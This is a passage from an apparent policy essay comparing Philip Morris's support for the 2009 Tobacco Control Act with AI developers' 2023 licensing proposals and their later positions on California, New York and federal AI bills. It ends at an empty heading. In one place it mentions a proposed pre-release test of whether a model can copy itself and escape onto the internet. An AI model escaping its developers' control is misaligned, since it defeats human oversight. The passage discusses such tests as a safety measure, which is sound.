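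Mergers make later comparisons harder. Reynolds had 28.3 percent of the market in 2009 and 28.1 percent in 2010. In 2015 it bought Lorillard, kept Newport, and sold several other brands to a competitor to satisfy the FTC. That left it with about a third of the market, but the gain came from the acquisition rather than from winning over smokers.

Total cigarette sales have fallen much further than Philip Morris's share. The table gives sales by the largest manufacturers. The first three figures are calculated from the yearly changes reported by the FTC (2012), and the others come from the FTC, including its *2022 Cigarette Report*.

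| Year | Cigarettes sold (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2008 | about 323 |
| 2009 | about 290 |
| 2010 | about 282 |
| 2020 | 203.7 |
| 2021 | 190.2 |
| 2022 | 173.5 |

The Act had little to do with the 10 percent drop in 2009, since it became law only in June. The federal cigarette tax had risen by 62 cents a pack on 1 April, as Newsday's *Here's how 2009 stacked up for Lorillard Inc* notes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FTC Report Shows U.S. Cigarette* cites that year as evidence that higher prices reduce smoking. Wholesalers also reduced their stocks, which made the fall in shipments larger.

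Sales fell by about 3 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, much as they had in 2008, before the Act. The decline then sped up to nearly 8 percent a year between 2020 and 2022. The Act could have affected these numbers, but it did not produce a visible break in the trend.

Philip Morris shipped about 149 billion cigarettes in 2009 and 61.8 billion in 2025. More than 90 percent of that fall came from the shrinking market rather than lost market share. If the company had kept its 2009 share, it would have sold roughly 6 billion more cigarettes in 2025.

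Philip Morris has made up for lost sales by raising prices. In 2025 it raised the list price of most Marlboro cigarettes four times, by a total of 71 cents a pack. Higher prices brought in $1.68 billion, slightly more than the $1.65 billion in operating income it lost by selling fewer cigarettes and cigars. The business earned $11 billion. Barriers to new brands may help keep prices high, but the company could also raise prices before 2009, because many smokers find it hard to quit. High prices also hurt the company by pushing some smokers to discount brands, which reached 31.8 percent of the cigarette market in 2025, up 2.2 points in a year.

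Nobody can say exactly how much of this the Act caused. It applied to every company at once, leaving no unregulated American cigarette makers for comparison, and state taxes, smoking bans, inflation and e-cigarettes all changed over the same years. But the data rule out a large shift of cigarette sales from other companies to Philip Morris, which its rivals had feared.

### How premarket review treated old and new cigarettes

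The Act's premarket review protected existing cigarettes more than anyone could have learned from its text, because the FDA took so long to apply it. As Altria describes the rules, cigarettes fall into three groups by date:

- Those on sale on 15 February 2007 and unchanged since then need no review.
- Those introduced or changed between that date and 22 March 2011 needed a report, filed by the second date, claiming substantial equivalence to an older product. They could stay on sale unless the FDA rejected the claim.
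- Anything introduced or changed later needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale.

A cigarette is substantially equivalent if it has the same characteristics as an older one, or if the differences do not raise different questions of public health. A company might meet this standard by showing that a new filter does not change what smokers inhale. It does not have to show that the cigarette is safe, so a new product may be as deadly as the old one.

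A full application has to meet the harder public-health test, which weighs smokers who might switch to the product against people who might start using tobacco because of it. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide.

The FDA received more than 3,000 reports of substantial equivalence by the March 2011 deadline. It announced its first decisions in June 2013, clearing two Newport cigarettes and rejecting four other products. It later decided not to review some of the reports and let those products stay on the market. In February 2026, most of the cigarettes Philip Morris sold still belonged to the middle group, and the FDA had not yet ruled on all of them.

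The delay did Philip Morris very little harm, because it could sell those cigarettes while it waited. A newcomer with the same cigarette would have had to wait before selling any. Altria believed that if the FDA rejected any of Altria's pending reports, cigarettes that were already authorized or exempt could replace the vast majority of the lost sales.

Reynolds and Lorillard had the same protection from newcomers, which helps explain why Philip Morris made no lasting gain at their expense.

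### E-cigarettes and the 2007 date

Few people in 2009 foresaw that the main challenge to cigarettes would come from e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine into a vapor. In 2016 the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes, cigars and nicotine pouches. The February 2007 cutoff that Congress had chosen for cigarettes affected e-cigarettes even more, because almost none had been on sale in the United States at that date. Manufacturers had hardly any earlier products to which they could show equivalence, so nearly all of them needed a full application.

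E-cigarettes already on the market in August 2016 could stay on it if their makers applied to the FDA by 9 September 2020. The agency counted applications from more than 500 companies, covering more than 6.5 million products. The number is high because each combination of flavor and nicotine strength counts as a separate product, and many small shops mixed their own liquids.

In 2016 the FDA estimated that a typical application for an e-cigarette would cost several hundred thousand dollars. Suppose the cost is $500,000, and a small company sells 50 flavors in four strengths. Applying for all 200 products would cost $100 million, unless the company could reuse research across applications. A large company with one device and two flavors could spend ten times as much on each application and pay only $10 million. The rule therefore favored companies with a few products that sold in large numbers,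 whether or not those products were safer.

By September 2022 the FDA had resolved more than 99 percent of the applications that arrived on time. Most were for e-cigarettes, and Altria reports that the FDA refused the vast majority. The FDA judged that many makers of flavored products had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people. Successful applicants needed strong evidence about the specific product, which usually meant paying for studies of its users.

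Some of the rejected companies sued, arguing that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. A federal appeals court agreed with them in January 2024. In April 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and found that the companies had received fair notice of what the FDA wanted.

By July 2025, the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products from only a few brands, including Juul, which it authorized that month. Reynolds held authorizations for its Vuse brand, and Japan Tobacco held them for Logic. Altria's subsidiary NJOY held authorizations for two devices, and in June 2024 the FDA also authorized menthol versions of them.

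Large cigarette companies owned most of the authorized brands, but not all of those brands had started there. NJOY was independent when it won its first authorization in 2022, and Altria bought it the following year for about $2.75 billion. A smaller company with enough money and research could pass the review, but authorization also made it a more attractive purchase for a larger company.

### The unauthorized market

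Most American vapers now use products that never passed the FDA's review. Altria estimates that flavored disposable e-cigarettes make up about 70 percent of the e-cigarette market, and believes that most of them evaded the rules. According to CSP Daily News, its chief executive made a stronger claim on an earnings call, telling investors that illicit products were more than 70 percent of the market. Altria has an interest in making the problem look large, but it also reduced the stated value of its own business because of these products, which makes exaggeration less likely.

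Unauthorized sellers avoided the review in several ways. Some never applied. Others switched to synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco and so was outside the FDA's authority until Congress changed the law in 2022. A few manufacturers now use nicotine analogues, chemicals that imitate nicotine's effects, which Altria says the law does not cover.

A license raises profits only if the government can keep unlicensed competitors out. In the economic theory, a company that pays for approval recovers the cost because its rivals either pay too or leave the market. Many e-cigarette companies did neither. They avoided the application costs that the Act imposed and could sell the flavors that the FDA was refusing to authorize, which gave them an advantage over companies that obeyed the law.

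### Altria's losses

Altria itself has done poorly in e-cigarettes. In 2018 it paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, then the leading brand. Teenage vaping, lawsuits and the FDA's growing hostility to flavored products destroyed most of Juul's value, and by the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250 million. It gave up the stake in March 2023.

NJOY has also lost most of its value. In 2025 Altria recorded $2.1 billion in costs for its e-cigarette business, nearly all of them write-downs. Altria blamed weak enforcement against illicit disposables. But a trade agency had also barred NJOY's main device from the United States in a patent dispute with Juul, which would have hurt sales even without illicit competition. NJOY's net revenue for the year, after returns and discounts, was minus $13 million.

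Philip Morris's supposed advantage in other alternatives to cigarettes faded as well. In 2009, Gorham thought the company was in the best position to attract smokers who wanted something else because it owned the largest smokeless brands. Altria's companies had 54.6 percent of the smokeless market in the last quarter of that year, according to Altria's *2010 Annual Report*. By 2025 they had 31.9 percent of oral tobacco, a category that now includes nicotine pouches. The leading pouch, Zyn, belongs to Philip Morris International, which split from Altria in 2008.

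Even Altria has had to wait for the FDA. It applied in May 2020 to keep selling its "on!" pouches and still had no decision almost six years later. The pouches stayed on the market in the meantime, and Altria shipped 178 million cans in 2025. The FDA issued the first authorizations for a newer version, "on! PLUS," in December 2025, 18 months after Altria applied.

In 2026 two Altria subsidiaries sued to make the FDA meet the 180-day limit, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's third-quarter results. They also asked the court to let products stay on sale if the FDA misses the deadline. After they sued, the FDA announced plans to change the review. The subsidiaries are sister companies of Philip Morris, which helped to pass the Act in 2009, and they were complaining about the slow approvals that Reynolds had predicted.

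### Enforcement and the bootlegger reading

In a 2016 article, Bruce Yandle, Jonathan Adler, Roger Meiners and Andrew Morriss applied Yandle's theory to e-cigarettes. They argued that health campaigners who wanted strict rules were helping cigarette companies and makers of nicotine patches, which stood to lose customers to vaping. Michael Siegel had similarly predicted in 2009 that the Act would protect cigarette companies from competition from less harmful products.

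Altria's current position partly supports this reading. The company wants faster approvals for its own products and stronger enforcement against products whose makers never applied. It supports state laws that require e-cigarette makers to certify that they comply with FDA rules, and it has sued manufacturers and sellers of illicit products in California. Some states exempt certain FDA-authorized products from their flavor bans, which makes authorization more valuable.

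Enforcement also helps Altria sell cigarettes. The company estimated that the US cigarette market shrank by 8 percent in 2025, and that people switching to other products, mainly illicit disposable vapes, accounted for 2 to 3 percentage points of the decline. Enforcement increased in 2026. AlphaSense reports that the number of adult vapers fell by about 1 million in a year, to 20 million, and that the decline in cigarette sales slowed to an estimated 5 percent in the third quarter. Altria's management linked the slower decline to less switching to illicit vapes. If that is right, some people who would have vaped are smoking instead, which is worse for their health.

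Altria's complaint clearly serves its interest, but it is also fair, because a company that spends years on an application has reason to object when competitors ignore the law. Altria did not create the conditions it now complains about. It also spent more than $15 billion on Juul and NJOY, which it probably would not have done if it were using the review simply to suppress e-cigarettes.

The public-health case for review is mainly about young people. Fruit and candy flavors attract teenagers who have never smoked, and for them an e-cigarette adds an addiction without replacing a more dangerous one. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids wants states and cities to keep cracking down on flavored products. The share of high school students who had recently vaped fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2024, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey.

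Premarket review may have contributed to this by keeping some flavored brands out of ordinary stores, but it is unlikely to account for most of it, since unauthorized flavored products were widely available throughout those years. In December 2019 Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The pandemic then closed schools, where many teenagers got their e-cigarettes.

### What smokers got from the Act

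About 21 percent of American adults smoked in 2009, and about 11 percent did in 2023. Much of this decline would probably have happened without the Act, since cigarette sales fell no faster in its first decade than before it.

The FDA has not yet used the Act's strongest powers. The law required graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but none were in force in February 2026. Philip Morris, which had endorsed the Act, sued to block the FDA's 2020 rule on warnings, and a federal court in Georgia struck the rule down in August 2025. The FDA appealed. In 2022 the agency proposed banning menthol cigarettes, which made up 36 percent of the major companies' sales that year, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal from White House review in January 2025. The FDA did not propose cutting nicotine to minimally addictive or nonaddictive levels until January 2025, and Altria expects the process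 to take several more years.

These delays have probably been worth more to Philip Morris than any advantage over Reynolds. The company kept selling its existing cigarettes while the measures most likely to reduce demand for them stalled. Other cigarette makers also benefited, including those that had opposed the Act. Philip Morris did not need to foresee any of this in 2009 to profit from it. Although it had supported the Act, it later sued to fight rules that carried it out.

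## AI developers ask for licensing and are accused of seeking a moat, 2023

When Philip Morris asked for regulation, cigarettes had been killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year for decades. The AI developers that asked for licensing in 2023 were worried mainly about models that nobody had built yet. Their motives are harder to judge because no statistics existed on the harm that a license would prevent.

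OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known request. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for the most capable AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation, according to a transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023), although Philip Morris had made a similar plea while he was a senator.

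### What the companies asked for

When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics, Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. It would also set tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether the model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

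Altman had in mind licenses for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. He did not think existing models needed them, and he admitted that artificial general intelligence might be a long way off. In written answers that June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He compared them to the licenses governments already require in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing.

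Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict the use of their models. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. Such a limit would be a poor way to protect a lead because it would help the developers behind them catch up, although in most industries an agreement among competitors to hold back their products would look like a cartel.

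Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call on 25 May. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed a new regulator that would license the most capable models and the data centers that run them.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the most careful licensing proposal in July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Three of the six main authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other contributors included a Microsoft scientist and several academics, though none spoke for their employers. The paper recommended that governments begin with safety standards and reporting requirements. It described licensing as one of several ways to enforce the standards, suited only to the riskiest activities, where other methods seemed inadequate.

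Other large companies were less keen on licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than the technology itself. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she softened this position later in the hearing. Google also preferred existing agencies. In a white paper that Microsoft quoted, it asked governments to have each sector's regulators update their rules for AI. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred a central body advising those regulators to a "Department of AI." Google's reluctance counts against the idea that the leading companies planned to use licensing to shut everyone else out, because Google was one of the few companies that could easily have obtained a license.

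Some people who did not sell AI also supported licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for how governments might approve advanced models, cites Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who told the Senate that "we need a licensing regime." It also cites a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would have required licenses and let regulators audit the companies seeking them.

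### How a license would work

A developer would need a license only for models above some threshold. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Microsoft proposed starting with compute and switching to capabilities as soon as researchers could define them.

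A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so compute is a convenient measure for regulators. But algorithms improve, and a later model may reach the same abilities with far less. A model's danger depends more directly on its capabilities, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that nobody could reliably predict those before training. A capability test is therefore of little use in deciding who needs permission to *train* a model.

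Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft proposed a numerical threshold for licensing. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but developers above it only had to report to the government and did not need its permission.

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. A deployment license is a form of premarket review, like the approval of a new drug. They thought a deployment license might not be enough for very dangerous models, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies often use their models internally first. A development license would let the regulator check a company's security before training started.

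Microsoft gave the fullest list of what an applicant would have to do. The applicant would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outsiders test the model, with several checkpoints. It would keep monitoring the model after release. The data center would need a separate license, which would depend on its cybersecurity, its physical security and possibly its compliance with export controls. Its operator might also have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run.

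Microsoft rents out data centers and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so it could expect to qualify for a license. But it said that developers should have a choice of several licensed suppliers and be free to build their own facilities, which would limit this advantage without removing it.

The regulator could revoke a license if the holder broke the rules. Anderljung and colleagues based this on financial regulation, where European authorities can already withdraw a bank's authorization. Revocation works well when an AI model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch off access.

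Licensing works badly for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, and no regulator can recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave researchers access to the parameters of a model called LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing its parameters until doing so seemed safe enough. Under such a standard, an open-weight developer above the threshold might fail to get a license however much it spent on testing.

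The proposals did not apply to small companies and open projects below the threshold. OpenAI's founders wrote that both should be able to work without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He conceded in written answers that protecting smaller firms from unnecessary regulation was still an open question. By 22 May he had repeated on Twitter, "to make this harder to willfully misinterpret," that rules should not constrain AI below a high threshold. CriptoTendencias, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduced the message.

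### The accusation

The suspicion had already come up at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a retired professor who has long criticized the AI industry, supported licensing but warned of a rule with "so much burden that only the big players can do it." Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's request as a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it.

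Critics soon said that the leading companies were seeking a moat, an investors' term for whatever protects a firm's profits from competitors. Their argument is roughly that tests, audits and compliance staff are largely fixed costs, which the largest companies can most easily afford, and that those companies already do much of this work. Altman said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and that he wanted future rules to build on the standards it had used. On this view, if the government makes the leader's own practice the legal minimum, the leader pays almost nothing extra while everyone else has to catch up. Legislators would not normally do a rich company this favor, but they might if they believed the alternative was a catastrophe.

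The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument in Yandle's terms in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared that AI would destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source projects. He added that some apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, because they earned salaries or grants for spreading alarm. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank banking law, which reformers had wanted in order to restrain the largest banks. He argued that it had left those banks larger.

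Andreessen also argued that the fear of extinction was baseless. His conclusion depends on this claim, because bootleggers can support a good rule as well as a bad one. He had an interest in the outcome too, since his firm invests in the kind of start-ups he thought a license would hurt.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group and later started several companies, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said these companies, which he did not name, were spreading the fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. On social media that month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another leading developer, of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He thought a few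 companies would probably end up controlling AI, which he considered a greater danger than the one the three men warned about. Meta had by then made open-weight models central to its strategy, so it stood to lose from the rules LeCun opposed.

A leaked Google memo seemed to explain why leading AI companies would want licensing. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023, less than two weeks before Altman testified, under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The Google researcher who wrote it argued that open-source developers were catching up fast. After LLaMA leaked, hobbyists had found ways to adapt it on ordinary computers for about $100, and the researcher doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good. If the leading companies had no lasting technical advantage, they had more reason to want regulation that would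 hold back competitors.

But the memo is poor evidence that anyone acted on this reasoning. It gave the opinion of one employee, who wanted Google to learn from open-source developers and work with them. He did not recommend lobbying for a license, and Google then argued against a new agency. He may also have overrated his competitors. Anderljung and colleagues mention a Stanford project that tried to reproduce ChatGPT for less than $600 by training LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model, and later research showing that such copies fall short of the original.

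The memo's author saw cheap copying as a threat to Google's business, while Anderljung and colleagues saw it as a threat to public safety, because a dangerous capability would spread just as quickly as a useful one. A rule that slowed the copying would help with both problems, so a company's support for it doesn't show which problem the company cared about.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of the accusation in advance, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulators who relied on those companies for expertise might come to favor them. They wanted governments to combine any licensing with powers to act against abuse of market dominance, and to consult academics and civil society before adopting it. Altman was less worried about concentration. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous to have only a few companies at the frontier,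 Altman said there were dangers but also a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

### The replies

Many scientists with nothing to sell had the same fears. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, both warned in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Hinton, who had left Google that spring, responded to Ng's interview by saying that he had resigned to speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit the story of a conspiracy by big technology companies. In May, he and Bengio had also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as had Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

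This is a good answer to Ng, who had suggested that companies created the fear, but a weaker one to Andreessen, who already assumed that most of the Baptists were sincere. Hinton's resignation is evidence about his own motives, but it doesn't show why OpenAI wanted a license.

Sam Altman and Shane Legg both warned about AI before they had any market share to protect. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, when the company was a year old and had nothing to sell. They may have kept the belief partly because it had become useful, and a person can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that a license is the best remedy.

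Altman did surprisingly little to frighten the senators at the hearing. Blumenthal read out the sentence from Altman's blog and supposed that it referred to jobs. Altman gave an optimistic answer about employment, and said that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus complained that he had not named his worst fear. If Altman had come to scare the Senate into protecting OpenAI from competitors, he would probably have used Blumenthal's question to do it. Marcus, who sat next to Altman and had no reason to flatter him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the risks was obvious. Altman also testified that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which makes personal financial gain a less likely motive, though executives often want their companies to win for other reasons.

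The companies' simplest defense was that licensing would apply only to the most capable models. It would leave alone most start-ups and hobbyists, the people Andreessen and Ng said it would crush. Critics could answer that a start-up would lose its exemption when it became a serious rival. The threshold for licensing might also cover more companies over time, either because ordinary models grew past it or because regulators lowered it. Anderljung and colleagues themselves mentioned the second possibility, which they called "regulatory creep."

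However, a company that reaches the frontier has already spent heavily on chips and engineers, and testing may add little to its costs. Altman told Booker that few companies would be able to train such models "just because of the resources required." If so, most of the barrier existed before anyone proposed a license. The accusation is more convincing for open-weight models. Meta could afford any test that OpenAI could, but it could not promise to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. A license might have forced a company with Meta's strategy to give up open publication at the frontier, which would have removed a cheap competitor to OpenAI's paid services. Ending open publication would also have addressed the risk that most worried supporters of licensing.

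### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

While Altman was asking Congress for regulation, the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and detailed documentation. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, on documents he had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had objected to amendments that might have classed general-purpose models as high-risk. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, even though customers might use it in high-risk ways.

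The AI Act text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties instead of treating them as high-risk by default. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. In May, about a week after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within two days.

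OpenAI opposed rules for the product it was selling but supported rules for products it had yet to build, which fits neither story well. The high-risk label would have cost a small developer relatively more than it cost OpenAI, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals might have welcomed it. The label might also have been acceptable, as a precaution, to a company that put safety above everything else.

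That position is consistent. Altman also told the Senate that current models did not need a license, and he could honestly have thought GPT-3 harmless and its distant successors dangerous. It was also the least demanding position OpenAI could take, because the European rules had published terms that would have applied to its existing business, while the American license had no text, threshold or date. OpenAI's support for the license in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or a scheme. Companies would show more of their priorities once legislators proposed binding terms, and Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down.

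### What policy experts said about capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the academic literature on regulatory capture and then interviewed 17 AI policy experts. They asked what results would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

The experts worried mostly about too little regulation. They feared that rules would be absent or weak, or would favor some goals at the expense of others. Andreessen's complaint was nearly the reverse, that the companies would get strict rules and profit from them. The two concerns can overlap, though. A company might support a license for hypothetical future models partly because debating it leaves legislators less time for the harms of present ones. Montgomery made a related point at the hearing when she warned against slowing down regulation of "real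 risks right now."

Of the 17 experts, 15 described agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on companies for money or access, and nine mentioned companies' control over information that regulators need. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Most of these methods are legal, and many are hard to distinguish from giving useful advice. For example, Kennedy asked Altman at a public hearing what the law should say, and then whether he would be qualified to administer it.

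The numbers show how many experts mentioned each method, which may have little to do with how well it works. The seventeen interviewees were chosen for their expertise and are not a representative sample, and experts who follow the same debates may repeat one another's impressions. Most importantly, interviews cannot establish what a law would have contained without the lobbying, or why a company lobbied for it. Philip Morris's internal files had provided some of those answers for tobacco, but Wei and colleagues had to rely on what outsiders, and occasionally insiders, were willing to tell them.

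## What AI developers did when binding bills arrived, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies training the largest AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have made them liable for catastrophes that reasonable care would have prevented. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though it did not include the licensing requirement that its CEO, Sam Altman, had proposed to the US Senate in May 2023.

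Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, partly because of the controversy, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

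Meanwhile, Congress considered preempting state AI laws, and in May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them. Senators then rewrote it so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December, and President Trump responded with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

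| Measure | Company and date | Position | What it had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, August 2024 | Opposed; wanted federal rules instead | The bill would apply to its next models |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, July and August 2024 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | The same, though it had already published a safety plan |
| SB 1047 | Google, 2024 | Objected | The bill would apply to its next models |
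| SB 1047 | Meta, June 2024 | Opposed | Possible liability for open-weight models that others modify |
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI, August 2024 | Supported | xAI was behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing |
| SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Opposed | Its investments in AI start-ups |
| SB 53 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead | It had already made such commitments |
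| SB 53 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Endorsed | It already did most of what the bill required |
| SB 53 | Meta, September 2025 | Called the signed law a positive step | Lighter duties than under SB 1047 |
| SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz, September 2025 | Criticized | Its investments in AI start-ups |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2025 | Welcomed the softened law and asked for a federal one | Much the same duties as in California |
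| Preemption | OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | Asked the White House for it | Both sell in every state |
| Preemption | Meta and Microsoft, June 2025 | Lobbied for the moratorium | Both sell in every state |
| Preemption | Anthropic, June 2025 | Opposed the moratorium | It favored transparency laws that the moratorium would block |
| Preemption | Nvidia, December 2025 | Spoke against separate state rules | It sells chips to nearly every developer |
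| Federal bills of 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Proposed similar powers without naming a bill | It would be among the first companies bound |

The table shows that developers' support rose as the cost of the measure fell. Most of the large developers fought SB 1047, the most demanding state bill. They accepted or tolerated the disclosure laws. They lobbied hardest for the moratorium, which would have left them with almost no AI-specific rules. Companies that hoped to raise their rivals' costs would have ranked these measures in roughly the opposite order.

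### OpenAI after its licensing proposal

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should deal with risks to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He also doubted that Congress would act.

Preferring federal rules is consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, which was about a federal agency. His next major appearance, on 8 May 2025, is harder to reconcile with that testimony. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous." The question was loaded, and a person can favor a light license while opposing a heavy one. But Altman himself had proposed that government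 approve the most powerful models before release, and he did not defend the idea.

OpenAI had by then proposed something quite different to the White House. Its March 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan suggested that developers cooperate voluntarily with a federal body in exchange for relief from state laws. That August, it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if the company had signed a safety agreement with federal testers or the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had signed both, so its proposal would have required it to do nothing new.

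In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him for documents, including his private messages about the bill. OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time, said it was trying to find out whether he was funding its critics. That could explain the subpoena, but it doesn't explain well why the subpoena covered messages about a state bill.

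Governments held their first AI safety summit in 2023, but the US federal government later worried more about overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's position moved in the same direction. The company may have been tactful, or Altman's support for a license may have depended on the idea being popular.

### How much did Anthropic ask for?

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking capture more often than any other company, and its record on SB 1047 is mixed. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety practices beforehand, and it wanted him to drop a proposed state agency. Wiener made many of these changes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that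 the company was not certain of this.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The claim of opposition fits Anthropic's July letter on SB 1047 but leaves out its August letter, which gave the amended bill lukewarm support. Lansing's broader point is still fair. Anthropic asked for a lighter version of SB 1047 and saved its full endorsement for SB 53, which mostly wrote existing practice into law. Anthropic itself noted that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did.

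Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence that it was willing to break with the industry. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that ten years was far too long, given how fast AI was changing, and that without a federal standard the country would have neither state nor national rules. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the White House were lobbying for the moratorium. Opinion within those companies was divided, however, and Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that well-designed regulation could help the field advance.

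### The money

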